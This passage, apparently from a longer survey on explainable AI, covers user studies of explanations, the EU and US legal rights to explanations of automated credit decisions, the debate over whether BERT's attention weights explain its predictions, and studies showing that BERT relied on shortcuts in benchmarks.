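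Understanding a model better also does not always make people trust it more, and asking them whether they trust it is a poor way to find out how they will use it. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the simple model's weights understood it better than people with the hidden eight-feature model and rated their confidence in it 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale, but they followed its predictions no more closely. In the second experiment, people who saw the weights again understood the model better, but the difference in confidence was not significant.

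Better understanding should sometimes reduce trust. In LIME's test with 27 students, the explanations worked in that most of the students who had trusted the bad classifier stopped trusting it. Likewise, more trust is good only if the system deserves it. Turek reports that trust in a self-driving system rose well beyond what explanations achieved when users could give the system advice as written rules. This is encouraging because the advice also made the driving safer.

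### How many explanations anyone tests

Most claims of explainability have not been tested on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian at MIT Lincoln Laboratory to search a large database, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI, excluding reviews. Only 253 had terms such as "human evaluation" or "user interview" in the title or abstract. At least three researchers scored each of these by hand. They excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128 had tested their method on people and 109 had not. The laboratory's news report gives 126 instead of 128, but both are 0.7% of the total. Suh told the laboratory that the team had expected 30 to 40%.

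The true figure is almost certainly higher than 0.7%, because the researchers never read the other 18,001 papers. They read a paper only if it had a word like "human" or "user" right before one like "test", "feedback" or "evaluation". The common phrase "user study" did not count. The 2018 abstract of the apartment experiments, which had 3,800 participants, has no matching phrase either.

Suh and colleagues argue that even if they had missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would still be only 7%. But smaller reviews that they cite found higher rates. In one review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about one in five had evaluated its method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. Another review found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, so at most about a third had any. These samples are small or selective, so they don't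 give a rate for the whole field either, but they suggest that tests on people are uncommon rather than almost non-existent.

Not every paper needs a test on people. Whether a saliency map is faithful to the network is a question about the network, so the 2018 sanity checks could address it without participants. Suh and colleagues make a similar exception for explanations that lead to a scientific discovery, which specialists can check directly. But a claim that doctors or loan officers will understand an explanation needs to be tested on them. Some researchers who ran no tests argued that experiments were unnecessary because their method was explainable by design, though the price model was also explainable by design.

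Even the 128 papers with tests often provided weak evidence. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. In many, students stood in for users such as pilots or doctors. In many, too, participants only said whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

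## The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, protects the people a model's output is about, whereas most experiments on explanations involve people who use the output, such as radiologists. If a computer refuses someone credit, that person can demand information about the decision. But for years lawyers disagreed about whether that information had to include the reason for the refusal.

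### The articles and the recital

Under Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR, an organisation that makes fully automated decisions with serious effects on people must tell them so, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks.

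Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. A decision still counts as solely automated if an employee merely clicks "confirm". Thomas Helbing's legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, describes a purely formal confirmation as insufficient.

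Recital 71 lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" alongside the right to challenge it, but none of these articles contains the word "explanation". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals do not create duties on their own.

### The dispute of 2016 and 2017

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation, letting people ask why an algorithm had made a decision about them. They thought an explanation would at least have to show how the inputs related to the prediction, and they expected this to be difficult for neural networks.

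Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining one of its decisions. The notices under Articles 13 and 14 are due before any decision is made, so they can only describe the system. They argued that Article 15 requires no more than this because it uses the same words. An earlier draft of the law had included a right to an explanation of specific decisions, and the legislators seemed to have left it out of the articles on purpose. Wachter and colleagues called what remained a "right to be informed".

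The disagreement was mainly about what makes information "meaningful". Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued later in 2017 that it has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, so it must help them use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. A general description of a credit-scoring system would rarely help them do this.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, largely settled the matter in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy.

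The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts how CK sought an explanation after a phone operator refused her for poor credit. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company that had assessed her to explain the logic of the assessment. The company refused, citing a trade secret, and lost in court in 2019. It had told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", yet the score it had sent her showed very good credit standing. When she tried to enforce the ruling, the City of Vienna decided that the company had already told her enough.

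A Vienna court then appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to hand over a list of scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

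Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in the 2023 SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. That ruling had already addressed a defence Dun & Bradstreet could have raised, that it only calculated a score and the phone operator made the decision.

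In CK's case, the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The judges reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it, so information that does not help them understand would defeat the safeguards in Article 22. Recital 71 supported this reading. Wachter and colleagues were therefore wrong about Article 15, but correct that the right covers only some decisions and does not generally require a company to disclose its whole algorithm.

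The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, even if the calculation is complex. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A list of a neural network's multiplications would fail for the same reason. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

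A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access that would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU found this rule incompatible with the GDPR. This procedure helps with the secrecy that Burrell distinguished from complexity, since the authority or court can examine a model that the applicant cannot.

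The phrase "actually applied" in effect requires a faithful explanation, but the judgment leaves open how to test whether an explanation is faithful. CK had reason to doubt the company's account, and the expert's list of other people's scores was meant to let her check it. Under the ruling, she may have to rely on an authority or court to check it for her. The Vienna court still has to decide the dispute, according to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

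### Counterfactual explanations

The judges suggested what is known as a counterfactual explanation, such as "with an income above 0.57, you would have got the loan". In 2017, the same year Wachter and Mittelstadt denied that the law required explanations of specific decisions, they and the computer scientist Chris Russell proposed this method as a way to give people useful reasons without opening the black box.

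The method searches for a small change to the application that would produce the desired result. If x is the actual application, x′ an altered one, f the model and y′ the desired output, it looks for

argmin over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the altered application's output is from the desired output, y′. The second, d, measures how much the altered application differs from the real one. λ weights the first term, and the software raises it until the output is close enough to y′.

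The two-unit lender refused an applicant with income 0.3 and debt 0.5, whose score was −0.2. Suppose the desired score is 0.01 and d adds up the changes. The unchanged application has a loss of λ × 0.21², or 0.044λ. Raising the income to 0.57 reaches the desired score, so the loss is only the change of 0.27. With λ = 1, the unchanged application has the lower loss, and the search would not return the higher income. With λ = 10, its loss rises to 0.44 and the higher income is better.

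The applicant could also get this loan with a smaller change than raising income alone. Reducing the debt to just under 0.3 takes a change of about 0.2. So does raising the income to just over 0.4 while reducing the debt to 0.4, and there are endless combinations in between. All of these statements are true of the model, but the applicant might hear only one.

Which change counts as smallest depends on how the lender measures distance. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much applicants typically differ. If this is 0.2 for income and 0.1 for debt, the distance is about 1.3 for raising income alone and about 2 for reducing debt alone. If the two deviations are swapped, the distances become about 2.7 and 1, so the advice changes from raising income to reducing debt even though the model is the same.

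This gives the lender some room to choose a convenient explanation. If the model would also have approved the same person at a different address, the lender could mention only the income, and the applicant would not learn that the address mattered. Giving several different counterfactuals reduces this risk, and so does leaving out impossible advice, such as being ten years younger. A regulator who can run the model could also test directly whether the address affects the decision.

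Even a well-chosen counterfactual cannot show that the income threshold is reasonable, and it does not describe the procedure inside the model. A court that took "actually applied" literally could ask for more than a counterfactual.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right does not cover a decision in which a person exercises real judgement but relies heavily on a model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers many of these cases. Article 86, quoted in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, lets the person affected demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or an employer, must provide the explanation, not the company that built the system.

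The right applies to decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes certain systems used in hiring, education, policing and migration. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness also count as high-risk. Article 86 excludes the listed systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

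Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* reproduces the matching recital, which refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, whereas the GDPR's word is "solely". Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a fully automated refusal like CK's would normally still fall under the GDPR.

The date on which Article 86 takes effect is somewhat unclear. The consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, with a list of exceptions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems, found in the first three sections of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and is not among the exceptions, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026.

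Article 86 may have little effect before December 2027. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is among the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that no Annex III system counts as high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay it.

The bank can also cite Article 111, which the European Union amended as well. Under that article, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would exempt most systems in use today from Article 86, even after 2027. A court might read it more narrowly, however, because the recital on this grace period explains it mainly as relief for the companies that supply such systems. Systems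 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, they must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Lenders must send this adverse-action notice whether a person or a machine made the decision, so the duty is wider than the GDPR right in that respect, though it is limited to credit.

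The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, and "you did not reach the qualifying score" is not enough. But the notice can be very short. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. An applicant therefore learns which factor counted against them, but not what would have changed the result.

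The commentary also lets lenders choose how to pick the reasons. They may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. These comparisons can produce different reasons, much as integrated gradients gave different scores with different baselines. Some lenders now use SHAP for this purpose, which also requires choosing a comparison group.

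In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule, stated that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give accurate reasons. The agency withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025 as part of a change of policy. Withdrawing guidance does not remove the duty to give reasons, because guidance only interprets the law. The duty is in the Act itself, and only Congress can repeal it.

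### A decision made with a language model

Suppose a lender gives a language model an applicant's bank statements and covering letter and asks it to approve or refuse the loan. The lender can say which documents it supplied, but not which parts of them the model relied on. The applicant's income, name, or spelling mistakes in the letter may have affected the decision.

The model can write a fluent reason for its answer, which would easily meet the requirement for a concise and intelligible explanation. But that reason may not match what the model computed, so the lender could not promise that it describes the procedure "actually applied".

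Counterfactuals are more promising, since the lender can change the income in the documents and run the model again without needing its parameters. The lender does need the same version of the model, which an outside supplier may have replaced by the time the applicant complains. Many language models also generate text partly at random, so the same application can get different answers. If a model approves 30 of 100 runs at the real income and 90 of 100 at a higher one, the lender can truthfully say that the higher income would have made approval much more likely, but the applicant might reasonably object that chance decided the case.

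Text can also be changed in far more ways than a form with two entries. A different tone in the letter might change the answer, and there is no obvious way to compare the size of that change with €100 more income. Changing one figure can also make the documents contradict each other, which may itself affect the model's answer. A lender can still test a short list of facts that should matter and some that should not, such as the applicant's name. This could satisfy a court that accepts the CJEU's suggestion about varied data, but it would not describe how the model reached its answer.

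A lender could avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to extract the income, debts and any missed payments from the documents, and using a simple scoring formula to make the decision. The applicant could check the extracted figures against the documents, and the explanation of the score would be exact. No current method offers the same assurance when the language model makes the decision.

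## BERT and the dispute over attention weights

Google researchers released BERT in October 2018, and it soon became a common starting point for software that classifies text or answers questions about it. Until then, most teams had designed a separate network for each task. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained one network on general text and adapted copies of it to eleven tasks. OpenAI's first GPT had already worked in a similar way, but it could use only the words to the left of each position, while BERT used the words on both sides.

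### One network for many tasks

The larger version of BERT has 340 million parameters in 24 layers, and the smaller has 110 million in 12. Devlin and colleagues pretrained both on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, using two tasks that need no human labels. In the first, they picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained BERT to predict the originals. In the second, BERT had to predict whether one passage had followed another in the source.

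To turn BERT into a complaint detector, a developer adds one output layer and fine-tunes the whole network on labelled letters. In the larger version of BERT, an output layer for two labels has only 2,048 weights, and the other 340 million parameters start from their pretrained values. Each result that Devlin and colleagues reported takes at most an hour of fine-tuning on one of Google's specialised processors.

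Pretraining made a model's behaviour harder to trace to its cause. The researchers who found the asthma rule could explain it from the hospital records they used for training. If a complaint detector based on BERT reacts oddly to the word "solicitor", the cause may be in the few thousand labelled letters or in novels and encyclopaedia articles that have nothing to do with complaints. Any other system built on the same pretrained network may have the same quirk.

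Since BERT's parameters were public, anyone could print every number that it computed for a sentence, and many researchers started with the attention weights.

### How a head computes its weights

Each layer of BERT contains several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights. The smaller version has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in total. A head multiplies the vector of each token by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. When it updates token i, the weight it gives to token j is

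αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

and its output for token i is

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and qᵢ·kⱼ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to one.

Suppose an attention head is updating "came" in "refund never came", and the query for "came" is (2, 1, 0, 1). The keys are (1, 1, 0, 1) for "refund", (1, 0, 3, 0) for "never" and (0, 1, 0, −1) for "came". The dot products of the query with these keys are 4, 2 and 0, and dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is their weighted sum, about (0.76, 0.33).

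Researchers had interpreted weights like these as explanations since attention became popular in machine translation around 2014. Here, the explanation would be that the head updated "came" mainly with information from "refund". This interpretation is tempting because the network already computes the weights, they look like percentages, and software can display them by shading the words.

### What BERT's heads attend to

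In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) called attention "naturally interpretable" and examined all 144 attention heads of the smaller BERT model. For each word, they took the other word with the largest weight as the head's prediction of a grammatical link, then compared these predictions with sentences that linguists had annotated.

Some of BERT's attention heads were good at identifying particular relations between words. One linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. Another linked words like "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for the same baseline. A third found an earlier mention of the same person or thing in 65% of cases, close to the 69% achieved by a program with hand-written rules. BERT had received no grammatical labels in training.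 No single head did well across all grammatical relations, though. The best scored 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word.

These results show that some weights match grammatical relations, but not that BERT's output depends on those weights. Clark and colleagues also found that BERT gave heavy attention to the separator token, which marks the end of each passage. This token appeared twice in their texts of about 128 tokens, so an even spread would have given it 1/64 of the attention, but in layers 6 to 10 it received more than half. Yet the gradients showed that changing this attention would barely affect BERT's predictions.

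They propose that a head puts its weight on the separator when its function doesn't apply to the current word. In the head that links objects to verbs, for example, the attention from most words that aren't nouns goes to the separator. A heat map of such a head would therefore be brightest at a token that contributes almost nothing.

### Attention is not Explanation

A few months earlier, in *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) had challenged the use of attention weights as explanations, although Wallace had once presented attention as a source of interpretability. They mainly tested recurrent networks, the standard design for text before transformers. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Their networks read each text in both directions, then used a single layer of attention to combine the vectors of all the words.

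"Attention is not Explanation" began by comparing attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, and the change in the output when the word is deleted. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. On film reviews, τ was about 0.37 for gradients and 0.30 for deletion. A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. For telling hockey posts from baseball posts, τ was only about 0.1.

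Then they changed the weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. In one test, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times. In another, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. They often found weights that were almost completely different. In one negative review, the network had given most of its attention to "waste". When they moved the attention to "was", the network still gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive.

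Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the result, and that a heat map highlighting either word is therefore misleading. There were exceptions, such as when a network had correctly recognised diabetes in a patient's notes. Shuffling the attention weights then often changed its answer, probably because a few words in the notes were decisive.

In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients and word deletion are imperfect measures of a word's importance, and that irrelevant words may have lowered the correlations between these measures and attention. But the two measures generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

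### Attention is not not Explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights by hand, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any real network would produce them. The average film review also has 179 words and the output is only one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

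Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On one set of news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They argued that such a task can't show whether attention explains anything, and dropped both news tasks. Attention did matter on the diabetes notes, where F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

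They also trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much attention weights vary in ordinary training. For diabetes, the weights on negative cases already varied widely, which made the altered weights look less remarkable.

Their third test was to train a complete second network that imitated the first one's outputs but used different attention. For each text, training minimised

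(difference in output) − λ × (difference in attention)

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. With λ = 0.001, the second network for film reviews had an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. Its attention was very different, with an average distance of 0.615 on a measure whose maximum is about 0.69. A real network can therefore reach nearly the same answers with very different attention, although the change was harder to achieve than Jain and Wallace's results had suggested.

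Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each set of weights to a simpler network that looked at every word separately, without its context.

| Weights given to the simple network | Film reviews (F1) | Diabetes (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| From the original recurrent network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| From the second network | 0.700 | 0.503 |

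The original weights helped most, so they had picked out words that are informative in themselves. The second network's weights were much less useful, even though that network had classified film reviews just as well. This is probably because a recurrent network can carry information from "waste" to the vector for "was" and use it there, which a network without context can't do.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that very different attention weights can produce nearly the same outputs, and warned against treating attention as the one faithful account of a decision. They argued that attention can still provide an explanation, though not the only one, and that people who want a plausible explanation don't need it to be unique. But Jain and Wallace's objection still holds for a judge or a refused applicant, who needs to know what the model relied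 on.

In a third test, Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers and recorded how the predictions changed. Their conclusion fell between those of the first two tests. Larger weights tended to affect predictions more, but gradients with respect to the weights often predicted the effect better than the weights' size did.

### Why the result carried over to BERT

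Jain and Wallace suspected that recurrent networks caused the problem by mixing information from different words. By the time the network computes its attention weights, the vector at "waste" contains information about the whole review. When they used a simpler network that processed each word separately, τ for film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

Each layer of BERT mixes information from different words. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured how such mixing affects the relationship between attention weights and each word's influence on the prediction. They used a small six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the correct form depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and recorded how the probability of the right answer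 changed. The rank correlation between this measure and the attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

BERT also computes far more attention weights than Jain and Wallace's networks, which had one per word. The smaller version of BERT computes about 2.4 million for a text of 128 tokens. Anyone who draws a heat map has to pick a layer and a head or average over several, and may end up choosing whichever map looks right.

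Some of the recurrent networks did almost as well with equal attention weights because they had already combined the words before the attention layer. This result does not carry over to BERT, where information can pass from one word to another only through attention. The weights as a whole therefore clearly matter in BERT, but there is doubt about whether a single weight shows how important a single word is.

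### A large weight on a short vector

Another problem with using attention weights as explanations is that they leave out vector length. In the attention formula, a head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, so each vector's contribution depends on its length as well as its weight. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5, more than five times as long.

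In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector, ‖αᵢⱼf(xⱼ)‖, instead of the attention weight αᵢⱼ alone. Here f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after the head's final matrix multiplication.

Norm-based analysis of the smaller BERT showed that the separator token's large attention weights came with short vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length. The token's contribution was therefore usually small, which supports the idea that heads attend to it when their usual function does not apply. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, a pattern that the weights alone did not show.

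Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer to translate German into English. They used its attention to match each English word to a German one and compared the matches with human annotations. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights alone and 25.0% with the lengths of the weighted vectors. Two standard word-matching programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

The norm-based analysis corrects a mistake, but only within one layer. It also ignores direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions would both get high scores even though they cancel each other out.

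### Following attention through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema tried to trace information from the last layer back to the original words. Their first method, attention rollout, averages the weights in each layer over its heads to get a table W, and adds the identity matrix I, a table that links each word only to itself:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Rollout includes the second term because a transformer layer adds its result to the vector it received, so a word keeps some of its own information. Rollout then multiplies together the tables for all the layers.

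Suppose that in the first of two layers, "came" has a weight of 0.8 for "never" and 0.2 for itself, and in the second layer it gives all its weight to itself. In a heat map of the second layer, "never" would seem irrelevant. But after the adjustment, the first-layer weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and the second-layer weights are 0 and 1. Multiplying them gives "never" a score of 0.4, because information from "never" had already reached the vector for "came".

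Their second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each word to the output. It is much slower than rollout. Doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by about 16, compared with 4 for rollout. *AtMan* (2023) says attention flow takes too much computation for large language models.

In the small transformer, rollout and flow both agreed with the word-replacement test much better than raw attention did. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.71 for rollout, 0.70 for flow and 0.29 for raw attention. The improvement nearly disappeared on a compressed version of BERT trained to classify film reviews, where the correlations with gradients on 100 examples were 0.13 for rollout, 0.14 for flow and 0.09 for raw attention. Rollout ignores the lengths of the vectors and assumes that every word keeps half of its own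 information in each layer, so it only roughly approximates what BERT computes.

Rollout also gives the same map whichever answer it is meant to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, so it can't separate the evidence for "complaint" from the evidence against it. In 2021 Chefer and colleagues addressed this by combining layer-wise relevance propagation with attention-weight gradients, which depend on the chosen answer. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight each attention head in rollout for transformers that classify images.

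*Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked in 2020 why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when saliency methods already existed. Integrated gradients, for example, account for every operation between the input and the output, including the parts of a transformer that attention weights leave out. But they depend on the choice of baseline, and Bilodeau's theorem applies to them too.

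AtMan changes a model's attention and measures the effect on its output, instead of treating the attention weights as importance scores. On a reading-comprehension dataset, it achieved an average precision of 73.7, compared with 23.1 for rollout. The comparison is somewhat unfair because rollout was meant for models like BERT, and the researchers had to adapt it to a model that generates text, where each word can draw only on earlier ones.

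### Attention in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use attention to study language models. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the visualisation tools BertViz and exBERT among the methods for explaining BERT. But recent papers often make narrower claims about what the weights mean. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses rollout to describe how attention spreads information between inputs, but states that this is not the exact path of the model's internal vectors.

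*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) calls attention weights a "routing" signal that does not directly show which information a model uses. The paper examines why a language model sometimes uses a word after being told not to. In the cases where the model was most likely to use the word, the forbidden word received 1.1% of the attention when the model disobeyed and 1.2% when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. A user looking at these weights could not have told which instructions would fail.

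*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of message that researchers inserted while a language model was breaking down. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour, and the only kind that changed it received less. The attention comparison covered 36 matched cases, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the earlier results.

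*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still defends attention as a partial explanation. Its model reads a legal case, gives each sentence an attention score and predicts which statutes apply. To check the scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring sentences and looked at how the predictions changed. This is a reasonable way to use attention, because the weights are only used to choose which sentences to test, and the evidence that a sentence mattered comes from removing it.

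## BERT's test scores and the search for what it had learned

In 2019 BERT-based models led the public rankings for GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and for SQuAD, a test of answering questions about Wikipedia passages. On some tests BERT scored almost as well as people. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) noted that the mechanisms behind these results were still unclear, and attention weights had not resolved the question. BERT might have picked up something like grammar and reasoning, or found shortcuts like the copyright tag in the horse pictures.

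### An argument test with a giveaway word

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task consists of short arguments with a missing step. Each question gives a claim, a reason for it, and two assumptions, called warrants, that could link them. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The reason supports the claim if other search engines don't redirect to Google, and undermines it if they all do. Picking the right warrant should require some knowledge of search engines and monopolies, which the test doesn't supply.

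Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned the larger BERT on the task's 1,210 training examples 20 times, with different random starting points. The best run scored 77%, while people averaged 80% without training in the task and 91% with it. The median run scored 71%, and five runs failed to learn the task at all.

The researchers found that the wording of the warrants gave away some of the answers. In 64% of the questions, exactly one of the two warrants contained the word "not", and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. "Cannot" and pairs like "will not" were also good clues, while other single words, such as "is", "do" and "are", were weaker.

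"Not" was the strongest single-word clue, but it can't explain BERT's score by itself. In the test questions, it pointed to the right answer only 52% of the time, so someone who followed it and guessed on the other questions would have scored below 52%. BERT must have combined many clues. Niven and Kao found that it relied on "not" less than two simpler models did, which suggests that it had learned when to ignore the word.

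To see how well BERT could score using only the clues, the researchers trained it on the warrants alone. Without a claim or a reason there is no argument to complete, yet the best run still scored 71%. Adding the reasons raised the best score to 75%, and adding the claims instead raised it to 73%. The researchers added these gains of four and two points to the 71% to account for BERT's full 77%. That calculation is rough, because best runs depend partly on luck. Adding either the reasons or the claims lowered the median score.

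Their balanced test is much stronger evidence. They added a copy of each question with the opposite claim, such as "Google is a harmful monopoly", which made the other warrant the right answer. Every word in the warrants then appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best run fell to 53% and its average to 50%, the same as guessing. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. This is a fair conclusion about a BERT model trained on these 1,210 examples, but the test doesn't show that BERT couldn't learn the task from better ones.

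### Sentences that share their words

A much larger benchmark had a similar problem. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right just by checking that all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. But that rule would give the wrong answer if the first sentence were "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge.

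In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for this rule in models trained on MNLI, a standard collection with 392,702 training pairs. They found 2,158 training pairs that fitted the rule and only 261 that contradicted it. They also considered two narrower rules. One is that a sentence implies any unbroken string of words within it, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". The other is that a sentence implies any complete clause within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

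The researchers used templates to generate 30,000 new pairs. In half of them, one of the rules gave the wrong answer. The smaller BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, had scored 84% on the ordinary test. On the new pairs, where guessing would score 50%, its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the rule gave the right answer.

| Rule | Accuracy where the rule works | Accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|
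| Same words in any order | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken stretch of words | 99% | 4% |
| Complete clause | 98% | 16% |

BERT got every pair wrong when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Three models without BERT's pretraining mostly did even worse than BERT on the pairs that broke the rules.

The new sentences were also harder for people than the ordinary ones. Online workers got 76% right, even after the researchers had excluded more than half of them for failing simple checks, and three linguists got 97%. But the workers did about equally well on pairs that fitted the rules and pairs that broke them, so the rules probably didn't cause their mistakes.

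McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs of the same types to BERT's training data. Its accuracy rose to nearly 100% on the new test and stayed at 84% on the ordinary one. To check whether BERT had just memorised the templates, they repeated the training with some types left out. BERT did well on some of the missing types, correctly rejecting 84% of inferences from sentences like "Probably the artists saw the authors", up from 8%. But on valid inferences from passive sentences, its accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The training data still contained many invalid inferences from passive sentences, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, which was to reject them all.

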